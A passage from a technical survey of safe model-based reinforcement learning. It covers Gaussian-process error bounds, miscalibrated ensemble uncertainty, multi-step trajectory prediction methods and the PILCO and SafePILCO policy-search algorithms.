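$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j)$$

With $s = 1$, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, while a function of the same height with ripples much finer than the length scale has a far larger norm. The engineer has to supply an upper bound $B$ on the norm of the true function. Without noise, setting $\beta = B$ is then enough, as *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes. In the one-point example, $B = 3$ gives a band of ±2.4 at distance 1 for the shorter length scale and ±1.4 for the longer one.

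Noise adds a second term. The version that most analyses use is

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}, \qquad \gamma_n = \max_{z_1,\dots,z_n} \tfrac12\log\det\big(I + \sigma^{-2}K_n\big)$$

where $R$ limits the noise and $\gamma_n$ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that $n$ measurements could reveal about the function. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a first measurement contributes 2.3. A second at the same place adds only 0.3, while one far away adds another 2.3. On a bounded region, a smooth function soon has little left to reveal, so $\gamma_n$ and $\beta_n$ grow slowly.

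The *plausible models* are all the dynamics functions inside the bands:

$$\mathcal F_n = \big\{ f : |f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)\ \text{ for every input } z \text{ and state coordinate } j \big\}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set of plausible models contains the true dynamics in every episode. When it does, a policy that stays within its cost budget under every plausible model also stays within it on the real system.

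The problem with the length scale remains despite the guarantee, because $B$ depends on the kernel. A bump with length scale 1 has norm 1 in the space for that length scale but infinite norm in the space for length scale 2. In the second space, no finite $B$ meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem does not guarantee the narrower band.

### When implementations guess the factor

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, checked whether implementations of SafeOpt and its variants use the proven factor $\beta_n$. SafeOpt tunes a controller by moving outward from settings known to be safe. Here the GP models the controller's performance as a function of its settings, but the error band works the same way. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced $\beta_n$ with a guess, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, so the published safety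 proofs do not cover these programs.

A first experiment used 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, with 10,000 data sets for each. With $\beta = 2$, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, though this share varied widely between functions. One likely reason is that all the data came from between 0 and 1. Far from the data, the band is just ±2, but a function of norm 10 can rise well above that. The proven factor is always larger than the norm, so here it would have been more than 10.

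A band that fails to contain the function somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with $\delta = 0.01$ for the proven factor. Performance in the table is the share of the possible improvement above the safety threshold.

| Error band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
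|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven $\beta$, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven $\beta$, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven $\beta$, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (their remedy) | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With $B$ too low, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, which is below the permitted 1%, but the theorem applies to each function separately, and on the worst one 13% of runs were unsafe. Doubling $B$ as a precaution kept every run safe but stopped two thirds of them from exploring at all. Violations also occurred when the length scale was four times too long, even with the correct norm. The paper's two figures for this test, 12.57% of all runs and 943 in 10,000 for the worst function, cannot both be right, but both are far above 1%.

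The correct $B$ would solve the problem, but Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Their remedy, *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO), takes the GP out of the safety decision. It needs a limit $L$ on how steeply performance can change and a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it adds every setting $x'$ for which

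$$y - E - L\,\|x-x'\| \ge h$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable performance. With $h = 0$, $y = 1$, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, everything within 0.45 of $x$ is safe. This holds with certainty if the two limits are correct. The GP still suggests which safe setting to try next, so a bad guess for $\beta$ wastes trials but causes no accidents.

Most engineers would find a maximum slope easier to judge than an RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the maximum slope from physics or an accurate simulation. But in their experiments they measured it on the true function and added 10%, which isn't possible on a new machine because the true function is unknown.

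### Replies

Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They instead estimate the norm from data, by generating 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and taking a value near the highest of their norms. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two, well within the allowed 10%. Their algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe. The proof assumes that the norms of the true function and of the random ones come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function.

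*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains why the RKHS norm is hard to estimate from data. The GP's interpolating curve is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, so its norm can only underestimate that of the true function. The paper proposes extrapolating the true norm from how fast the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate.

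Valid bounds also differ in how much they limit a controller's performance. In a simulated control task in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller using the type of bound that Fiedler and colleagues had used in SafeOpt had the lowest success rate of those compared. Meanwhile, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) still describes a fixed $\beta$ as sufficient in practice.

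### More data, and neural ensembles

Exact GP regression on $n$ transitions becomes slow as $n$ grows, because the agent has to factorise an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$. A hundred episodes of the trolley give 10,000 transitions and a matrix with 100 million entries, and doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. Approximations replace the kernel with a limited number of fixed functions, so that computing time grows only in proportion to $n$. The approximation adds an error, which the band must include to remain valid. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives such a band for control.

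For large data sets and many state variables, most researchers use an *ensemble* instead, a handful of neural networks that they train on the same task from different random starting weights. Each member predicts a mean $\hat f_m$ and a variance $v_m$ for the next state, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\hat f_m)^2}{2v_m} + \tfrac12\log v_m$$

The first term punishes a variance that is too small for the errors, and the second one that is needlessly large. The variances stand for aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty the agent uses the members' *disagreement*, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives:

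$$\mu(s,a) = \frac1M\sum_m \hat f_m(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \frac1M\sum_m \big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

Low disagreement between ensemble members does not protect against model bias. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the members as converging to identical predictions where there are data and disagreeing elsewhere, but nothing forces them to disagree. A GP's variance rises away from the data by construction, whereas five networks that have only seen a level track between 0 and 0.5 metres may all predict that the track stays level. If it slopes downhill after that, they will agree and all be wrong.

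### Latent models for images

An agent with a camera does not receive the trolley's position and velocity. It has to build its own state from the images, and one frame shows no velocity. The usual solution is a *recurrent state-space model*, the design behind a well-known family of agents named Dreamer. It keeps a memory of the past and a compact random state $z_t$, called *latent* because nobody measures it directly. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, write its parts as

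$$\underbrace{q(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)}_{\text{encode the image } o_t}, \quad \underbrace{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{predict without it}}, \quad \underbrace{p(o_t \mid z_t)}_{\text{redraw the image}}, \quad \underbrace{p(r_t \mid z_t)}_{\text{predict the reward}}$$

The model is trained to reconstruct images and predict rewards accurately, with a penalty for the gap between the first distribution and the second. After training, the agent can run the second part alone to simulate an episode without observations. To measure epistemic uncertainty, researchers add an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) argues that the variance of these predictions mixes noise with lack of knowledge, and instead measures how much the full predicted distributions differ.

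### The right order but the wrong size

An ensemble that only ranks its predictions by reliability can be useful, but setting a safety margin also requires the size of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested both on a published five-member ensemble model of a walking four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. The one-standard-deviation band was too narrow by a factor of 6.6 at the first step and 31 over 100 steps.

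Singh attributes this partly to the design. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The program also feeds their average prediction back to each of them at every step, which stops differences from building up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the coverage to 33%. The members' own variances had also collapsed, because the code computed the loss as the squared error of a random sample from each prediction. The expected value of that loss is $(\hat f_m - y)^2 + v_m$, which is smallest when $v_m$ is zero.

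*Recalibration* corrects the scale of the predicted uncertainty with data that the model has not trained on. In its *conformal* form, the agent records the largest ratio of error to predicted standard deviation in each held-out episode, then multiplies all predicted standard deviations by a high quantile of these ratios. With 19 held-out episodes, using the largest ratio gives error bands that cover a whole new episode with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the errors. This guarantee requires the new episode to come from the same conditions as the old ones, and a safe explorer breaks that requirement when it changes its policy to see something new.

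Singh fitted a separate factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. One standard deviation covered the expected share of errors, but two standard deviations covered only 84% of errors over 100 steps instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. All these data came from one robot with one gait, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

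### Away from the data

Ensembles did poorly in several 2026 experiments that tested them in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between ensemble disagreement and error near the task policy's data, but 0.03 under random actions.

Berger and colleagues trained recurrent latent models on four simulated tasks and started imagined episodes from the states with the highest disagreement. Over the 50 steps of each episode, disagreement soon dropped to its normal level while the error kept growing. The imagined episodes seem to drift back towards familiar latent states, regardless of what the real system would have done. They also overestimated reward, so an agent that treats low disagreement as a sign of accuracy could prefer a policy because the model predicts its outcome wrongly. An ensemble working on measured positions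 and velocities did better in their comparison because its disagreement stayed high when its predictions became unstable.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the physics instead of the starting state. An ensemble of networks predicts the next image features as a simulated robot pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's position rose 2.8-fold, but the networks' disagreement fell to 77% of its usual level. A change of lighting, which left the physics unchanged, raised disagreement by 13%. The networks had trained with a single level of friction and had learned not to use the block's motion between frames, so a larger or more varied ensemble would probably not help. The test covers one task and three lightly trained networks, although the original, fully trained model did not use the motion either.

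*UNIQ* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling disagreement a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions unseen during training. It cites work from 2017 and 2019, though it rescales the disagreement values because their size depends on the task. In response to this kind of evidence, Khan and Šiljak argue that the standard tests, which corrupt the images or move to a new city, change the inputs but not the rule that links inputs to outcomes.

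A slippery floor would not change the variance of a GP with fixed settings either, because that variance depends only on the inputs. If the trolley's track gets wet, the uncertainty band at a familiar position and speed stays as narrow as before. The agent can detect the change by comparing each prediction with what happened. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, this one-step error doubled on the slippery floor, but the agent can measure it only after taking the step.

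## Predicting many steps ahead

A dynamics model predicts one step, which for the trolley is a tenth of a second, but a policy has to stay safe for a whole episode of 100 steps. The usual solution is to feed each prediction back into the model as the next input. The first step causes no trouble, because the agent knows the starting state and a Gaussian process (GP) gives a normal distribution for the next one. At the second step the input is itself uncertain, and the agent has to average over every state the trolley might have reached:

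$$p(x_2) = \int p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_1)\,dx_1$$

Each $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is normal, but its mean and variance depend nonlinearly on $x_1$, so their average over $x_1$ is not normal and generally has no formula. Predicting the third step requires averaging over that unknown distribution, and each later step has the same problem.

Training a separate model for each number of steps would avoid the problem. According to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025), such models give an exact normal distribution at every step, but their inputs must include all the actions taken so far. The trolley's model for step 100 would have 102 inputs. Most researchers therefore apply a one-step model repeatedly and approximate the integral.

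### Moment matching

*Moment matching* replaces the predicted distribution at each step with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Suppose the input $z$, the state and action together, has a normal distribution, and the GP predicts the change of state $\Delta$ with mean $\mu_n(z)$ and variance $\sigma_n^2(z)$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\Delta] = \mathbb E_z[\mu_n(z)], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\Delta] = \mathbb E_z[\sigma_n^2(z)] + \mathrm{Var}_z[\mu_n(z)] + \sigma^2$$

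The first variance term comes from lack of data and the second from not knowing the current state, while $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the jolts. The next state has mean and covariance

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mathbb E[\Delta], \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta] + C + C^\top, \qquad C = \mathrm{Cov}(x_t, \Delta)$$

The term $C$ accounts for the policy's corrections. If a policy halves the distance to the target at every step and the distance has variance 1, the change has variance 0.25 and $C$ is −0.5. The new variance is then $1 + 0.25 + 2(-0.5) = 0.25$, which is correct for a halved distance. Without $C$ it would be 1.25, and the prediction would spread out while the real system converged.

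With the squared exponential kernel, these averages have exact formulas. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) also describes a version that needs less computation because it replaces the GP's mean with a straight line around the current prediction. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) still uses a linear approximation of this kind because it is fast, although Scampicchio and colleagues warn that it can overestimate or underestimate the spread. Moment matching gives the exact mean and variance at the second step, but from the third step on, its input is already an approximation, so both can be wrong.

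### When the distribution splits

Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, constructed a system on which moment matching fails badly:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(x)\,x^4 & \text{if } |x| < 1 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A state that starts between −1 and 1 shrinks to 0 within a few steps, and a state that starts anywhere else never moves. If the starting state is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.6, it falls outside this range about 20% of the time, so the true variance never drops below 0.39.

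Applied directly to $h$, moment matching gives the correct variance of 0.45 after one step. But it then assumes a bell curve around 0 with that variance, which has only 13% of its probability beyond 1. This treats the rest of the stationary trajectories as if they had moved inside, where the next step pulls them towards 0. The variance falls to 0.29, 0.13 and 0.02, and is practically zero by the fifth step. An agent using this prediction would act as if every trajectory ended at 0, when one in five has not moved.

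Polymenakos and colleagues found the same collapse with a GP they trained on data from this system, for initial variances up to 0.6. At an initial variance of 0.1, the error hardly matters because only about 0.2% of starting points lie beyond 1.

### Sampling trajectories

An agent can estimate the risk without assuming any shape for the distribution of future states. It draws a next state at random from its model, continues from there, and repeats this for thousands of episodes. The estimated risk is the share of episodes that pass the 1-metre mark.

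How the agent draws the states affects the uncertainty it predicts. Suppose the track has an unknown slope that changes the trolley's speed by the same amount at every step, and the agent's estimate of this change has a standard deviation of 0.01 metres per second. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the speed is 1 metre per second. If the simulation draws a new slope at each step, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation is only 0.1 metres per second. Moment matching in its usual form also underestimates the uncertainty in this way, because it treats the model's error as independent at each step.

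In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with 20,000 simulated trajectories for each of several simple systems. They fix it by adding each sampled transition to the GP's data before drawing the next, so that every trajectory follows one consistent dynamics function. This is exact for the GP, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. If they instead draw an approximate function made from a limited number of fixed building blocks, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Ten blocks gave nearly the same results in their examples, though a complex system may need hundreds or thousands.

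### Quadrature and tubes

*Numerical quadrature* replaces the integral with a weighted sum over chosen states. It can represent a split distribution, but the number of states it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grids used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Polymenakos and colleagues note that the existing error bounds for quadrature with GPs apply only to trajectories that get steadily closer to a target, so they don't cover a car that has to back up first.

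Newer methods choose the states more efficiently and bound the error. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) places the states where the probability is high, and its bound holds for an unlimited number of steps under some conditions. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri, 2026) uses a mixture of many Gaussians, which can have several peaks. Both methods take the dynamics function as given, so any error in a learned model is additional.

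The *Wasserstein distance* in these bounds measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two distributions can be close by this measure and still give very different probabilities of crossing a sharp limit. For example, a trolley that always stops at 0.999 metres and one that always stops at 1.001 metres are only 2 millimetres apart, but only the second passes a 1-metre limit. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (2024) uses total variation instead, which limits the error in the probability of any event. According to Figueiredo and colleagues, however, its bounds grow with every step and soon become uninformative.

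*Tubes* track a set that contains the state, without assigning probabilities within it. Scampicchio and colleagues describe a method that starts with an ellipsoid, moves it through a linear approximation of the dynamics, enlarges it by the GP's error band and the approximation error, and encloses the result in a new ellipsoid. If the band is valid, the real system stays inside the tube. But the method assumes the worst dynamics separately at each step, even if no single function could be that bad everywhere. In a car simulation in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the ellipsoids were extremely large after 14 steps, less than a second of driving.

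Prajapat and colleagues sample whole dynamics functions from the GP instead. If a random function has a chance of at least $q$ of lying within $\epsilon$ of the true dynamics everywhere, then

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

functions are enough for at least one to be that close, with an overall failure probability of at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, that means 528 functions if $q$ is 1%, but 5.3 million if $q$ is one in a million. The agent simulates all of them and adds a margin for $\epsilon$ and the noise, and the resulting tube contains the real trajectory at every step at once. With 20 million functions, the tube was narrow enough to guide the car through a 51-step lane change. A pendulum needed only 70. The guarantee requires bounded noise and a correct bound on the RKHS norm of the true dynamics, which engineers rarely know, and the researchers estimated part of $q$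 by simulation.

| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | Low | Misses separate peaks and persistent errors | None |
| Trajectory sampling | Many simulated episodes | Any shape, with random error | Only statistical, and only for the GP |
| Quadrature | Rises steeply with the number of state variables | Any shape | Error bounds in some settings |
| Ellipsoid tube | Low | Often far too wide | Real system, if the error band is valid |
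| Tube from sampled functions | Up to millions of simulations | Tighter with more samples | Real system, under the norm and noise limits |

Predictive controllers use both kinds of tube to keep their plans within limits.

### A bound on how far the GP can stray

Polymenakos and colleagues take a different route and put a box around the prediction at each step, without assuming any shape for the distribution inside. Let $\hat x_t$ be any fixed prediction, such as the mean from moment matching, and let $e_t = \|x_t - \hat x_t\|_1$ be its error. If $I_t$ is the set of states within $K_t$ of $\hat x_t$, their theorem gives

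$$P(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) \;\le\; P\Big(\sup_{x \in I_t} \|\hat x_{t+1} - f(x,a_t)\|_1 > K_{t+1}\Big)\,P(e_t \le K_t) \;+\; P(e_t > K_t)$$

The last term covers trajectories that miss the next box because they had already left the current one. Any other trajectory starts from a state in $I_t$, so its error is at most the *supremum*, the largest error from any state in $I_t$. The recursion begins with $P(e_0 > K_0)$, which follows from the known distribution of starting states.

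The supremum is random, because the GP is uncertain about $f$, and its distribution is hard to calculate. For $n$ state variables, Polymenakos and colleagues use the bound

$$P(\sup > K_{t+1}) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\eta_i^2/(2\xi_i)}, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{K_{t+1} - m}{n} - 12\int_0^{\lambda_i}\!\sqrt{n \ln\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt n\,L_i D}{z}+1\Big)}\,dz$$

where every $\eta_i$ must be positive. The number $m$ is the largest gap between $\hat x_{t+1}$ and the GP's mean for any state in the box, and $\xi_i$ is the largest variance there. The integral allows for the many places in the box where the function could happen to be extreme. It grows with the side length $D$ of the box and with $L_i$, which limits how quickly the GP's random deviations can change from one state to another. The upper limit $\lambda_i$ is half the largest standard deviation of the difference between two such deviations.

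The agent then chooses the thresholds one at a time. It picks a $K_0$ that covers nearly all starting states. For $K_1$, it tries several candidates and keeps the smallest one for which the bound stays below a permitted probability $\delta$, then does the same for each later threshold. Missed trajectories carry over from step to step, so a tight box early on leaves less of $\delta$ for later steps. For example, an agent that knows the starting state and allows 5% over ten steps can allow 0.5% at each step. With one state variable, $\eta$ must be about 3.5 standard deviations.

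Finding the extremes of the mean and variance over a box takes the most computation. The program repeatedly subdivides the box, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Polymenakos therefore still uses moment matching to improve the policy and suggests using the bound only for the safety check before a trial.

### Experiments with the bound

On the system that splits, the 95% boxes widened as the initial variance rose and contained the sampled trajectories that moment matching had missed. On a system whose states stay normally distributed, moment matching was already accurate over ten steps, and the new bound also held.

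The next test was mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Polymenakos and colleagues trained a GP on 500 random actions and then predicted the effects of five chosen actions, with $\delta = 0.1$. Of 1,000 trajectories from the simulator, 91.6% stayed within the bounds. The margin around the predicted position grew from 0.020 to 0.225, and the margin around the velocity grew from 0.020 to 0.595. The final velocity margin was larger than any velocity predicted during the run, so after five actions the bounds allowed the car to be moving in either direction.

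Feedback can stop this growth. Polymenakos and colleagues tested five linear or quadratic systems with up to three state variables, using 300 data points for each GP. Each margin started at 0.165, and each run lasted five transitions. In a one-variable system without control, the margin grew to 0.186, but with a stabilising controller it shrank to 0.163. In the quadratic system, one margin fell to 0.005. In another system, one margin stayed at 0.165 although the true state was converging, so the bound does not always reflect convergence.

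They also drew 1,000 trajectories from each real system. Between 3.5% and 9.6% of transitions violated the bounds, within the permitted 10%. The bound is conservative for the GP, so rates near 10% may mean that errors in the learned model offset some of this conservatism, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to each step separately, like a per-step chance constraint. With $\delta = 0.1$ and six steps, a per-step guarantee alone would allow up to 60% of trajectories to leave the boxes at some point. The recursion seems to support a stronger result, because its value at the last step already includes the probability missed at earlier steps, but Polymenakos and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole trajectory.

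The factor $P(e_t \le K_t)$ also relies on the assumption, which Hewing and colleagues criticise, that the model's error is new at each step. An easy fix is to replace the factor with 1, which removes the need for the assumption but makes the bound slightly looser.

The more serious restriction is that the theorem describes trajectories of the GP, so it applies to the real system only if the true dynamics are a random draw from the fitted GP, with the right kernel and length scale. The tubes of Prajapat and colleagues cover the real system, but only under assumptions about its norm and noise that are hard to check.

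### Compounding error and short rollouts

Even a prediction with no randomness in it goes wrong if small model errors build up. Suppose the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$, and the true dynamics increase the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for the same sequence of actions, the error after $k$ steps satisfies

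$$\|\hat x_k - x_k\| \le \epsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the limit is 0.01 for $L = 0.9$, 0.1 for $L = 1$ and 138 for $L = 1.1$. These are worst cases. For the trolley without feedback, $L$ is about 1.05 and the formula allows an error of 2.9, but if the model overestimates the velocity by 0.001 metres per second at every step, the predicted position is off by half a metre, which is still enough to hit a wall. A policy that corrects deviations lowers $L$. In the pendulum test by Prajapat and colleagues, $L$ was 0.96, so the total error could never exceed 25 times the one-step error.

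Model bias makes the problem worse because policy improvement can exploit these errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as predicting compact latent states instead of images, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

The most common remedy is a short *rollout*. The agent starts from a recorded real state, predicts a few steps, and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return. Most methods stop after 1 to 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). In experiments on nine tasks reported in *Reinforcement Learning*, agents with a one-step model usually performed best with rollouts of one or two steps.

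Short rollouts can miss danger, however. A trolley at 0.6 metres moving at 1 metre per second can no longer avoid a violation, but a three-step rollout under full braking ends at 0.87 metres without one, so the agent has to rely on its value function or a separate cost estimate to recognise the danger. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues for longer rollouts partly because discounting then reduces the effect of errors in the value function. Its agent continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This works only if uncertainty rises with error, but in the latent models that Berger and colleagues tested, disagreement fell while the error kept growing.

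A model can also predict several steps at once from a *chunk* of actions, so it feeds its own output back less often. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), chunks of 10 actions gave smaller errors and better policies than chunks of 5 or single actions in rollouts of 50 and 100 steps. Chunks of 25 reduced the error further but did not improve the policy, because choosing 25 actions together is much harder to learn.

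## Policy search with Gaussian process models: PILCO and SafePILCO

To improve a policy, an agent needs to know how well the policy would perform and which way to change the policy's parameters. PILCO, short for *probabilistic inference for learning control*, calculates both from a Gaussian process (GP) model without simulating random episodes. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) designed it to learn a task from scratch, without demonstrations or equations describing the machine, but they set no limit on danger. SafePILCO adds an estimate of the risk and a check before each run of a new policy.

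### How PILCO improves a policy

PILCO follows the usual learning loop without the safety step and predicts each episode by moment matching.

The reward depends on the distance to a target state and levels off at zero far away:

$$r(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_{\text{target}}\|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\Big)$$

Moment matching gives a Gaussian for every predicted state, and the average of this reward over a Gaussian has an exact formula. In one dimension, with a predicted mean at distance $d$ from the target and a predicted standard deviation $s$, it is

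$$\mathbb E[r] = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+s^2}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+s^2)}\Big)$$

When $\sigma_r = 0.25$ and the trolley's predicted mean is at the zero mark, 0.8 metres from its target, the expected reward is 0.01 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.16 for $s = 0.5$. When the mean is at the target, the narrow distribution has the higher expected reward, 0.93 compared with 0.45 for the wide one. The agent therefore prefers uncertain outcomes when it is far from the target and predictable ones when it is close. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, the longer journal account of PILCO, describes this as automatic exploration. However, this preference can conflict with safety, because the wide distribution around the zero mark has 2.3% of its probability beyond the 1-metre mark, and a trolley at 1.1 metres still earns a reward of 0.49 for being near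 the target.

To find the direction of improvement, PILCO differentiates the prediction. Let $b_t$ stand for the predicted mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ at step $t$ together. They depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$ through every earlier action, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb E[r(x_t)]}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[r(x_t)]}{\partial b_t}\,\frac{db_t}{d\theta}$$

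$$\frac{db_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial b_t}{\partial b_{t-1}}\,\frac{db_{t-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial b_t}{\partial \theta}$$

In the second line, the last term is the direct effect of the parameters through the latest action, and the other term carries forward the effects of earlier actions. As an example without uncertainty, suppose a policy with one parameter $k$ multiplies the distance to the target by $1-k$ at each step. If the distance starts at 0.8 and $k = 0.1$, the distance after one step is 0.72, and its derivative with respect to $k$ is −0.8. The derivative of the distance after two steps is $0.9 \times (-0.8) - 0.72 = -1.44$.

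Every factor in the recursion has an exact formula if the policy is linear or a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. A real motor has a maximum force, so PILCO passes the policy's output through the function $\tfrac98 \sin x + \tfrac18 \sin 3x$, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by that maximum. The mean and variance of a sine also have exact formulas when its input is Gaussian, so the gradient still has one too.

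Exact gradients make large policies practical because they avoid the noise in gradients estimated from sampled episodes, which grows with the number of parameters. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used them to tune a policy with 1,816 parameters to swing up a double pendulum on a cart. However, the computation is slow because the time per predicted step grows with the square of the number of data points and roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. A linear approximation runs 5 to 10 times faster than moment matching, but in the journal experiments it solved a simulated pendulum task in about 83% of tests, compared with about 95% for moment matching, largely because it underestimated the variance.

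### What PILCO achieved in 2011

Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely hanging pendulum. The agent had to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart, which it learned from 17.5 seconds of experience in a handful of trials. All seven earlier algorithms in their comparison, published between 1999 and 2010, needed at least ten times as much interaction, and two of those only had to balance the pole. PILCO succeeded because it used the GP's variance as well as its mean prediction. When the researchers discarded the variance, learning failed. The journal account reports a success rate on the simulated task of 94.5% with the variance and 0% without it. Random pushes never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the model has to extrapolate there, and without the variance the policy search treats the extrapolated predictions as certain.

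PILCO learns quickly, but not necessarily safely. It learned to balance a simulated unicycle in about 20 trials. A trial ended when the unicycle hit the ground, which happened quickly in the five initial random trials. The final policy kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 tests. A model-free learner would probably have fallen far more often, but 20 trials that can each end in a fall would still be unacceptable to someone with only one real unicycle.

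PILCO can also avoid obstacles if the designer adds a penalty for hitting them. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, a robot arm found paths around obstacles without any collisions, even during training. The policy kept well away from the obstacles at first because the model was uncertain, and a wide predicted distribution overlaps more of the obstacle and so incurs a larger penalty. But the designer still has to choose the penalty's weight, and PILCO has no check to stop a bad policy from running if the weight is wrong.

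### From a predicted trajectory to a probability of safety

Polymenakos and colleagues replaced the penalty with a probability of safety. They called the algorithm SafePen in an extended version of their paper and later SafePILCO. The designer specifies a set $S$ of safe states and a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$, and the agent may run a new policy only if the estimated probability of a safe episode exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

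The calculation begins with each predicted state separately. The probability that the system is safe at step $t$ is

$$q_t = \int_S \mathcal N(x \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,dx$$

For the trolley, this is the area under the bell curve short of the 1-metre mark. With several state variables, the integral has no simple formula, so Polymenakos requires either the safe set or the unsafe set to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Standard software can then approximate the integral accurately. Several boxes together can cover an irregular obstacle.

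For the whole episode, SafePILCO multiplies the results:

$$Q(\theta) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

The product would be exact if safety at each step were independent of safety at the others, but a trolley that was past the mark a tenth of a second ago is likely to be past it now. With $q_t = 0.99$ over 25 steps, the product is 0.78. The true probability can range from 0.75, if no two unsafe steps fall in the same episode, to 0.99, if all the unsafe steps fall in the same 1% of episodes. The lower bound of 0.75 holds whether or not the steps are independent.

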